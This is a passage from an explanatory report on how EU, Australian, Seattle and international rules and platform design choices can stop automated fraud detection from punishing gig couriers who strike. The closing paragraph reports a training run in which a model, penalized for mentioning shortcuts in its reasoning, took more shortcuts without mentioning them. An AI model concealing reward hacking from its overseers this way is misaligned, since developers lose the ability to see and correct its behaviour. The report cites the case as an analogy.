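A human decision is also a weak safeguard if the person approves whatever the software flags. In the invented example of a protest that led to 484 flags in one day, a single reviewer working eight hours would have about a minute for each. Spending 20 minutes on each would take about 20 reviewers. The directive requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee the effects of automated decisions, with the training and authority to override the software. It also protects these people from dismissal for doing so. But the sentence that requires a human to decide on suspensions sets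 no minimum review time and doesn't require a conversation with the worker. Courts could fill this gap with the test from the Amsterdam appeal ruling, in which Uber had to show that its review was more than symbolic.

Seattle's law will soon regulate what a company must show, as well as who reviews the case. From June 1, 2027, the Seattle Office of Labor Standards will be able to enforce a company's duty to investigate fairly before deactivating a worker and to show that a violation more likely than not occurred. In the invented protest example, fewer than half the flags were right even on an ordinary day, so a flag alone would not meet this standard. The rule would also stop a company from blocking workers when it was only 5 percent sure of fraud, even if that was the cheapest policy.

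Uber Eats deactivated Umair Ayyub, a courier in Canberra, even though his performance score had risen above the company's 85 percent target after a final warning. On April 10, 2026, a three-member bench of the Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal, found the automated deactivation unfair and ordered Uber Eats to restore his access, according to HCAMag's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work*. The case did not involve a strike, but a striker whose score had dipped and recovered could make much the same argument.

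#### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act will add duties for employers as well as platforms. It classes AI as high-risk if a company uses it to decide on promotion or dismissal, to assign tasks based on people's behavior, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. Companies will have to tell workers when they use such systems, assign competent people to oversee the systems, and keep the logs for at least six months. These duties will start on December 2, 2027, after an amendment postponed them, according to The National Law Review (July 2026).

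The logs could help a worker prove what the software flagged before a manager became involved. But the Act may not cover every fraud detector, because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Act might therefore not cover an analyst's rule that bans anyone with more than ten cancellations, even though it would cover a trained model that reached the same result. The Platform Work Directive covers both kinds of system.

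Warehouse workers have the most to gain from the Act, since the directive doesn't protect them. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* argues that the risks of automated management are not unique to platforms and calls the EU's current rules fragmented.

### Data that platforms may not use

The European Union directive also bars platforms from using automated systems to infer whether someone belongs to a union or to predict whether people will exercise fundamental rights such as collective action. Platforms may not process data about private conversations, including those between workers and their representatives, or collect personal data while a worker is neither working nor offering to work.

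These bans would stop a platform from building a model that ranks couriers by how likely they are to organize a strike, or from tracking couriers' phones at a rally while they are logged out. Platforms must also give workers a private way to contact each other and their representatives, and may not monitor it.

The bans give much less protection to a courier whom a detector flags after a strike. A program that labels a gap in someone's working hours as suspicious has neither predicted a strike nor inferred union membership. It has failed to identify the strike, and the directive does not prohibit that failure. The platform also doesn't need to collect anything from the courier's phone during the strike, because it already has a record of when the courier logged off and returned.

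The ban on inferring union membership could make it harder to protect strikers. Suppose a platform wants to remove strike days from its reliability scores. If it used software to infer which absent couriers were union members, it would probably break the directive. It can avoid this by ignoring all absences in the affected city during the strike, including those unrelated to the strike.

Managers can also learn about a strike without an automated system, for example if a courier shows them a group chat. The directive's data bans would not apply in that case, but the GDPR might, because it gives special protection to information about union membership.

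More generally, Convention 193 requires countries that ratify it to ensure that platforms don't reuse workers' data in ways that conflict with rights such as freedom of association. De Stefano concludes that companies could not process data to identify organizers or predict who might organize. The convention does not list these uses, so national lawmakers would have to spell them out.

### Protection against retaliation

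The European Union directive bans platforms from removing workers for using the rights it gives them. If a worker presents facts that suggest this happened, the platform must prove it had another reason. A similar rule helped the unions in Bologna.

The protection covers workers who ask for an explanation, demand a review or file a complaint, so a courier who loses an account after requesting a review can use the easier rule of proof. Because the directive does not create a right to strike, a courier who loses an account after striking needs some other law, such as the discrimination law that the Bologna court applied.

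The directive could still help strikers indirectly. It requires countries to presume that a platform worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Couriers who win employee status would gain whatever protection their country gives striking employees. National courts must also be able to order platforms to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential. A courier could ask for the original alert, the case notes and the decisions about colleagues with similar records.

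Convention 193 requires countries to prohibit deactivation on "discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds", whether or not the worker is an employee. It also commits them to respect freedom of association on platforms, but does not mention strikes. How well it protects a self-employed striker will depend on what national law makes unlawful.

Seattle's rules for 2027 require companies to apply their deactivation policies consistently to all workers. If a company deactivated a union spokesperson for ten cancellations but not other workers who also cancelled ten times, it could break this rule even without proof that it meant to punish the union.

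### Getting the account and the money back

If a decision violates a worker's rights, the European Union directive gives the platform two weeks from the day of the decision to correct it. If correction isn't possible, the platform owes compensation. The platform also has two weeks to answer a request for review, but that deadline runs from the day it receives the request. A courier who waits five days to request a review could therefore get an answer on day 19, five days after the platform should have corrected the decision. Workers can also seek compensation through a court or another impartial body.

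Authorities can fine platforms that break the rules on algorithmic management up to the GDPR maximum of 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

The directive withholds these rights to an explanation and a review from self-employed workers who count as "business users", a term from a 2019 EU regulation for people who offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary as part of their trade. That regulation gives them separate rights. A platform might argue that its self-employed couriers are business users, and whether they are will depend on how courts classify the platform's service. The requirement that a human decide on suspensions applies even to business users.

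Australia has the most decided cases. Its law protects "employee-like" workers who have used a platform regularly for at least six months and earn less than a set limit. Before deactivating them, the company has to follow an official code that requires a warning in most cases, written reasons, time to respond and, on request, a discussion with a company representative. A deactivation that follows the code isn't unfair. Otherwise, the tribunal decides whether it was unfair and, if so, can order the company to restore the account and pay for lost work.

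In *Gopal Bandameeda v Amazon Commercial Services Pty Ltd* (2025), the Fair Work Commission process revealed how Amazon had handled a complaint against a delivery driver. Bandameeda had made about 22,000 deliveries for Amazon Flex and had its highest rating, "Fantastic". In April 2025 a customer complained that he had entered a house to leave a package. He said a man inside had told him to. Amazon suspended him and gave him 48 hours to respond. He replied in under two hours and, because he had difficulty with English, gave phone numbers for his wife and a friend. Amazon called neither and sent its final notice less than 24 hours after the first.

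The commission treated his email as a request for a discussion, which Amazon had failed to arrange. Amazon's witness could give only a second-hand account of how the company had reviewed the case. More than eight months after the deactivation, the commission ordered Amazon to restore his access and pay lost earnings.

Drivers have won several similar cases. In *Sajid Saleem Warraich v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd Trading AS Uber* (2025), the Fair Work Commission ordered Uber to reactivate a driver because Uber had not followed the code. In January 2026, the commission ordered Uber Eats to reactivate a courier named Khan and compensate him (Fair Work Commission, 2026).

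A company can't necessarily avoid a reactivation order by restoring a worker's account first. In the Fair Work Commission's *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), Uber restored a driver's access after 41 days, just before it had to answer his claim. The commission still made a reactivation order and told the two sides to work out his lost pay. This matters for strikes because a platform could otherwise block organizers until a protest was over, restore their accounts and owe them nothing.

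These decisions don't show how often Australian platforms make mistakes, since they leave out workers who never filed a claim or who settled. None of them involved a strike.

### When the accusation is fraud

Companies have good reasons to keep parts of a fraud investigation secret. One is to hide the exact limits from cheats, as Uber wanted to do in Amsterdam. Another is that someone who learns of an investigation early can move money or warn accomplices. Platforms may also need to act within minutes if a thief has taken over a worker's account.

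If an exemption for fraud let a company refuse to give reasons or a review whenever it suspected fraud, however, an innocent worker would lose the means to show that the suspicion was wrong. In the invented protest example, an exemption that applied to everyone flagged would keep the evidence from 90 fraudsters and 394 honest people. Such an exemption would also give companies a reason to call an act fraud instead of a breach of contract, and some platforms' terms already use the word for behavior that deceives nobody.

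| Law | What it allows when a company suspects fraud |
|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | No exemption in its articles; a person has to decide, and reasons are due by the day a suspension starts |
| GDPR | National law may authorize automated decisions to prevent fraud, with safeguards |
| Australia's code | The company may skip the warning if it has reasonable grounds to suspend the worker at once |
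| Seattle's ordinance | The company may deactivate at once for "egregious misconduct" |
| Convention 193 | No fraud exemption, but countries have to protect commercially sensitive information |

The EU directive comes closest to a sensible rule. A platform can investigate in secret while the worker keeps working, because it must give written reasons only once it acts against the worker's account. To suspend someone at night, it needs a person on duty. That costs money, but Grab says an analyst already reviews cases from its newest system before it blocks anyone. Courts that order a platform to disclose secret evidence must also have ways to protect it, so the company can defend a decision without publishing its detection rules.

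The GDPR leaves more room for automation. Its preamble names fraud prevention as a purpose for which national law may authorize automated decisions.

In Australia, companies have tried to widen the exception for serious cases. Al Hussein, a driver whom Uber accused of sexually inappropriate behavior, brought a case to the Fair Work Commission. Uber argued that the code did not apply to serious misconduct and that the commission therefore could not find the deactivation unfair. It raised the same objection in another case. Australian regulations list fraud as serious misconduct, so companies could also use this argument against drivers accused of cheating. If an allegation were enough to set the code aside, the most serious accusations would get the least scrutiny. Requiring the company to prove the misconduct first would avoid this.

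A company can follow the code and still remove someone for a money-related offense. Fair Work Mate's *[2026] FWC 2442* summarizes the case of an Uber driver whom two passengers accused of asking for payment outside the app. The commission dismissed his claim because Uber had complied with the code.

Seattle's exception depends on what counts as egregious misconduct. If a company could classify a mass log-off as egregious because the log-off cost money, the company could deactivate the participants before investigating. The duties to prove a violation and to keep penalties proportionate should make that harder from June 2027. Convention 193 has a similar weak point in its clause on commercial information. De Stefano argues that companies can't use this clause as a blanket reason to refuse explanations, and Mexico's government made the same point during the negotiations.

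### Bargaining over deactivation in Massachusetts

Drivers in Massachusetts are trying to settle these questions in a contract. The App Drivers Union, which the state certified in the spring of 2026, represents more than 70,000 ride-hailing drivers and began talks with Uber and Lyft in August. By November 17, when drivers planned a rally in Boston, the two sides had tentatively agreed on grievances and arbitration but not on the process before a deactivation, according to *Rideshare drivers plan rally amid Uber, Lyft contract talks* (Solis, 2026).

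The union's principal officer, Mike Vartabedian, said the app had locked out drivers who merely shared a name with someone else. Some drivers said they had failed a photo check after shaving. Lyft wants drivers to have "meaningful recourse" but insists on being able to act quickly on serious safety concerns. Uber did not comment.

Whether a company suspends a driver before or after investigating determines who is harmed by a mistake. Suppose a driver earns $150 a day and an investigation takes ten days. If the company suspends first, an innocent driver loses $1,500 and has to recover it through arbitration. If the company has to investigate first, an innocent driver loses nothing, but a dangerous one carries passengers for ten more days. That risk is a strong argument for immediate suspension after a credible report of assault. The argument doesn't apply to drivers who log off or decline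 a trip in protest, because they aren't endangering a passenger during the investigation.

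## Can automated oversight be designed to leave room for dissent?

To avoid penalizing strikers, a platform seems to need to know who is striking, but couriers have good reason not to tell it. In Davao, Foodpanda offered suspended riders their accounts back in exchange for information about the protest. A company that listed strikers to protect their scores could just as easily use the list to punish them. It can't safely rely on software to identify strikers either, because a log-off alone doesn't show why a courier stopped working, and the EU's Platform Work Directive bans automated systems from inferring who belongs to a union.

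To avoid this dilemma, a platform can choose not to penalize an absence even if it doesn't know why the courier was absent, and it can require evidence of deception before punishing anyone for fraud.

### Asking couriers or their union

The most obvious option is to let couriers give a reason for missing a shift. Suppose 300 couriers strike and the app's list of reasons includes "strike", but only 60 dare to choose it. The other 240 lose points, and the company has the names of the 60 most willing to oppose it openly. A single option called "protected absence", covering illness, childcare and strikes, would reveal much less.

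A platform could also give each courier, say, six unscored absences a year without asking for a reason. If 1,000 couriers used all of theirs, there would be 6,000 absences a year, or about 16 an evening. The allowance would protect even a protest by five people. It would not protect couriers throughout a long strike, or those who had already used up their absences when they were ill.

A strike notice from a union could cover a strike of any size or length. The notice would give the date, hours and area but no names, and the platform would not score any absence in that area. The Bologna case against Deliveroo offers a precedent, since the unions there acted for riders they did not name. Purificato explains that the judge also checked that the unions represented the interest at stake, relying on their statutes, which commit them to fighting discrimination at work and representing people under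 every kind of contract. A regulator could use a similar test to decide whose strike notices count.

Couriers may object that advance notice gives the company time to find replacements. Because a platform can recalculate scores, the union could instead send its notice for score corrections the morning after the strike. Where couriers organize through chat groups and have no union, a public labor office could confirm the strike to the platform without naming anyone.

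### A design that uses only totals

A platform could also protect strikers without any notice by looking only at how many couriers are online. In an invented example, it expects 1,000 couriers on a Friday evening, with a standard deviation of 40, and 700 appear. The fall is

$$\frac{1{,}000 - 700}{40} = 7.5$$

standard deviations. If the platform's rule is to ignore individual absences whenever the fall is at least three deviations, nobody loses points that evening. The rule would have the same effect in a snowstorm or an app outage, so nobody has to establish the cause.

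A protest by 50 couriers causes a fall of only 1.25 standard deviations, so it gets no protection. The platform could lower the threshold, but it would then also ignore absences on many ordinary evenings.

| Threshold in standard deviations | Fall needed | Ordinary evenings exempted by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 50 couriers | About 39 a year |
| 2 | 80 couriers | About 8 a year |
| 3 | 120 couriers | About one every two years |

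These figures assume that attendance follows a normal distribution. With a threshold of three, a protest by 120 couriers would trigger the exemption only half the time, because attendance might otherwise have been above average that evening. A protest by 200 would trigger it about 98 percent of the time.

Counting by district would make small local protests easier to detect. Suppose the city has ten equal districts whose attendance varies independently. Expected attendance in each district is then 100 couriers, with a standard deviation of about 12.6, so a protest by 50 couriers in one district would lower its attendance by about four standard deviations. Across the ten districts, the platform would also exempt an ordinary evening about five times a year.

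The company could defeat this design, even unintentionally, by bringing in replacements. In Hong Kong, riders said Foodpanda raised pay on strike days. If a bonus attracted 250 extra couriers while 300 were on strike, the number working would fall by only 50 and the strikers would lose their protection. The platform should therefore count only the couriers it expected before the strike, such as those who had already booked a shift.

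Past strikes can also distort the baseline. If the platform calculates the standard deviation from the last 30 evenings and one of them was the strike, the deviation rises from 40 to about 67. The next protest would then need about 210 people instead of 120 to be exempted, so the platform should leave exempted evenings out of the calculation. It should also give its expected numbers to a regulator in advance, so that the platform can't lower them when it hears about a strike.

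The totals determine only whether the software scores absences. The platform still has every courier's log-off time, and a manager could use those times to identify the strikers, so couriers would still need legal protection against retaliation.

### Would cheats hide behind the exemption?

Some couriers would benefit from the exemption without striking. Suppose 60 couriers miss a booked shift for no good reason on an ordinary evening. If another 300 strike, one in six of the 360 unscored absences would be unrelated to the strike. This does little harm, because the 60 still lose their pay for the evening and the platform can identify habitual no-shows on other days.

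Triggering the exemption on purpose would be expensive. If couriers earn $60 an evening, 120 of them would have to give up $7,200 in total to avoid losing a few points. If that many are willing to do so, the platform is probably facing a dispute. Someone with 120 fake accounts could do it more cheaply, but the accounts would first need a work history that led the platform to expect them to work.

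The exemption should apply only to absence. The usual checks on payments and locations should continue, because a courier could still log in during a strike and invent deliveries. The platform could exclude brief log-offs meant to raise fares by measuring attendance over the whole evening, so that drivers who return after ten minutes count as present.

A platform needs to count coordinated refusals separately, because couriers who refuse orders are still online. If the citywide acceptance rate falls far below normal, the platform could stop scoring refusals for the evening. The cause might be a boycott or a pay cut that made the offers unattractive, and in either case the refusals wouldn't show that an individual courier was unreliable. The platform could still score couriers who accept orders and then cancel them, since that leaves customers waiting.

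### Penalties that a company can undo

A wrong flag does less harm if the company's first response is easy to reverse. Irani describes the "friction" Amazon can apply to customers it suspects, such as a picture puzzle, a request for a phone number, or a delay until they speak to customer service. A platform could give workers this gentler treatment too. If it doubts a $40 delivery, it can hold back the $40 and let the courier keep working. Holding back pay doesn't suit a courier flagged for logging off for the evening, because there is no doubtful payment.

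Suspension is only partly reversible, because a courier who gets the account back after ten days has still lost ten days' income. If the platform had to pay suspended couriers their average earnings during a review, it would have a financial reason to avoid careless suspensions. In the earlier invented example, the detector flagged 484 people on the day of a protest, 300 of them only because they had joined it. At $100 a day each, suspending all 484 for a three-day review would cost the platform $145,200. Setting aside the 300 protest flags first would save it $90,000.

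In this example, the 90 flagged workers who are guilty of fraud would receive a total of $27,000 during the review. The platform could reclaim it after proving fraud, though it might struggle to collect from people who used false identities. Strikers would be paid only for days after the strike when they wanted to work and could not.

The most direct protection is to require proof that a worker used deception for gain before imposing any lasting penalty for fraud. The reviewer would check whether a courier faked a location, an identity or a delivery to get paid, without needing to know who was on strike. An ordinary log-off involves no false statement, so it could not be fraud under this rule.

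Proving fraud takes time, though, and a cheat could continue in the meantime. The platform would still need to withhold disputed payments, and to suspend accounts immediately when it had evidence of identity theft or a danger to passengers. The rule also doesn't protect workers from a reliability score, so the platform would need an exemption for absences as well.

### What a courier needs to win an appeal

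Even a well-designed system will make mistakes, so couriers need a way to challenge its decisions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends that private companies have a separate internal appeal unit, with an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator for cases the unit can't settle. It cautions that review bodies may have limited independence and access to data if they depend on companies for their authority. An outside reviewer matters for strikers because the internal unit belongs to the company they struck against.

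Courts and regulators also have to decide how much evidence a courier needs. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes evidence sufficient to start a review from evidence sufficient to overturn a decision. A low bar for a review would make sense in a strike case. A courier could point out that the penalized log-off coincided with a known strike, and that would be enough to suspend the penalty until someone had examined the case. Overturning a fraud finding would require more, such as showing that the company had no evidence apart from the log-off.

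*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of help for someone who receives an unfavorable decision. Recourse leaves the decision in place and tells the person how to get a better one next time, while contestability helps them show that the decision was wrong. An app that tells a striker to attend 95 percent of shifts in future offers recourse, which is little use to someone who thinks the strike should never have counted against them.

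Their definitions also show how a company can follow its own method correctly and still punish an innocent person. Suppose 40 percent of couriers with a certain record are fraudsters, and the company blocks anyone whose probability of fraud is above 30 percent. Blocking a courier with that record is correct given what the company knows, but it is wrong for the 60 percent who are honest.

An honest courier needs what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, meaning relevant facts the software did not consider. Their example is a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts. A courier could produce the public call for the strike. They argue that a company committed to punishing only fraudsters should then reverse its decision by its own standards.

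This argument works if the company blocked the courier by mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside disputes about the standards themselves. If a company's policy is to remove strikers, proof that a courier was on strike shows that the company applied its policy correctly. The courier then needs a law against the policy and someone outside the company to enforce that law.

They also propose using disagreement between equally good models as evidence. Suppose a company could have trained 100 equally accurate fraud models, and 70 of them would block a certain courier while 30 would not. Whichever group is right, a model picked at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about that courier. This test could fail for strikers, because all 100 models might agree if earlier strikers were labeled as fraudsters in the training data.

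An explanation alone may not be enough for a courier to win a legal challenge. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the cases that had ended, people who obtained some evidence of how the system behaved won 101 of 109, while those who obtained none won one of 11. Four people received detailed explanations but no such evidence, and all four lost. Stewart cautions that this does not prove the evidence caused the wins, since lawyers tend to drop weak cases and people with strong cases may find evidence easier to get. The comparison group is also very small, and one person classified all the cases.

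Stewart proposes letting people test the system themselves by submitting up to 50 altered versions of their record and seeing how the result changes, without seeing the model's code. For fraud detection, where open testing could help cheats, a licensed representative would run the tests. This arrangement could also make it harder for companies to justify broad exemptions for fraud. Irani notes that a California law requires online marketplaces to give written grounds for suspensions but exempts information that would hinder a fraud investigation.

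A union representative could run such a test by replacing the strike evening in a courier's record with an ordinary one. If the fraud score fell from 0.72 to 0.31 and the company's threshold was 0.60, the strike evening pushed the courier over the threshold. Under Stewart's proposal, the company would then have to justify the difference. If the score barely changed, the company probably had another reason for the flag, and the representative could ask what it was.

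### When the "attacker" is a protester

People who secure software face a similar problem in other fields. Security researchers usually call anyone who interferes with a system an attacker. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, which discusses research on how to trick machine learning systems and how to prevent it, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) point out that the attacker could be a pro-democracy protester, or an academic checking whose data the system was trained on. Their main example is facial recognition, which can't tell whether a person in a mask is a protester or a bank robber, so a defense that defeats masks works against both.

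They also warn of an arms race. In their scenario, a government uses facial recognition to suppress a peaceful protest, so the protesters cover their faces. The government adopts software that compensates for the masks, and the protesters switch to clothing and glasses designed to confuse it. Eventually the government identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. Albert and colleagues admit that this may seem far-fetched, but each step relies on a technique that researchers had already published.

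A platform could start a similar escalation if it tried to catch every courier who used a strike exemption without striking. It might check phone locations to see who attended the rally, then read chat groups to see who supported it. These checks, some of which the EU directive would forbid, would give the company the list of strikers that the exemption was meant to make unnecessary. Leaving 60 absences unscored for couriers who weren't striking seems a much smaller problem.

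The comparison has limits because Albert and colleagues are mainly concerned with governments that use surveillance against dissidents, whereas a delivery platform also has to protect honest couriers from people who steal their orders or identities. Under their argument, platforms can still have strong fraud detectors, but engineers should ask who else a new defense will affect. A ban on automated data collection, for example, stops thieves from copying customer data, but it could also stop a researcher from testing whether strikers receive worse offers.

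Albert and colleagues want companies that sell machine learning systems to build in records of how clients use them, and to refuse to help clients strengthen the systems against people defending their rights. This could matter for gig work because companies can buy fraud detection from outside suppliers. Irani reports that Amazon has marketed its own fraud detection as a service called Amazon Fraud Detector. A supplier could include a setting that stops the system from scoring absences during a strike and records who turns the setting on or off. Albert and colleagues concede that voluntary measures did little to stop governments from abusing commercial spyware, so a regulator would probably have to require such a setting.

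Penalizing people for being open can also leave a company less informed, and AI training offers a partial parallel. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally penalized a model for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning. According to figures from Google's full safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while mentions of them fell by 61 percent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Workers may likewise stop announcing strikes if a company punishes them for doing so, as Foodpanda did in Davao. The parallel is only partial because a developer is entitled to train a model not to take shortcuts, and needs to see its reasoning to do so, whereas a strike is not a defect for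 a platform to correct. Workers also have rights, including in many countries the right to organize without telling the company their plans.
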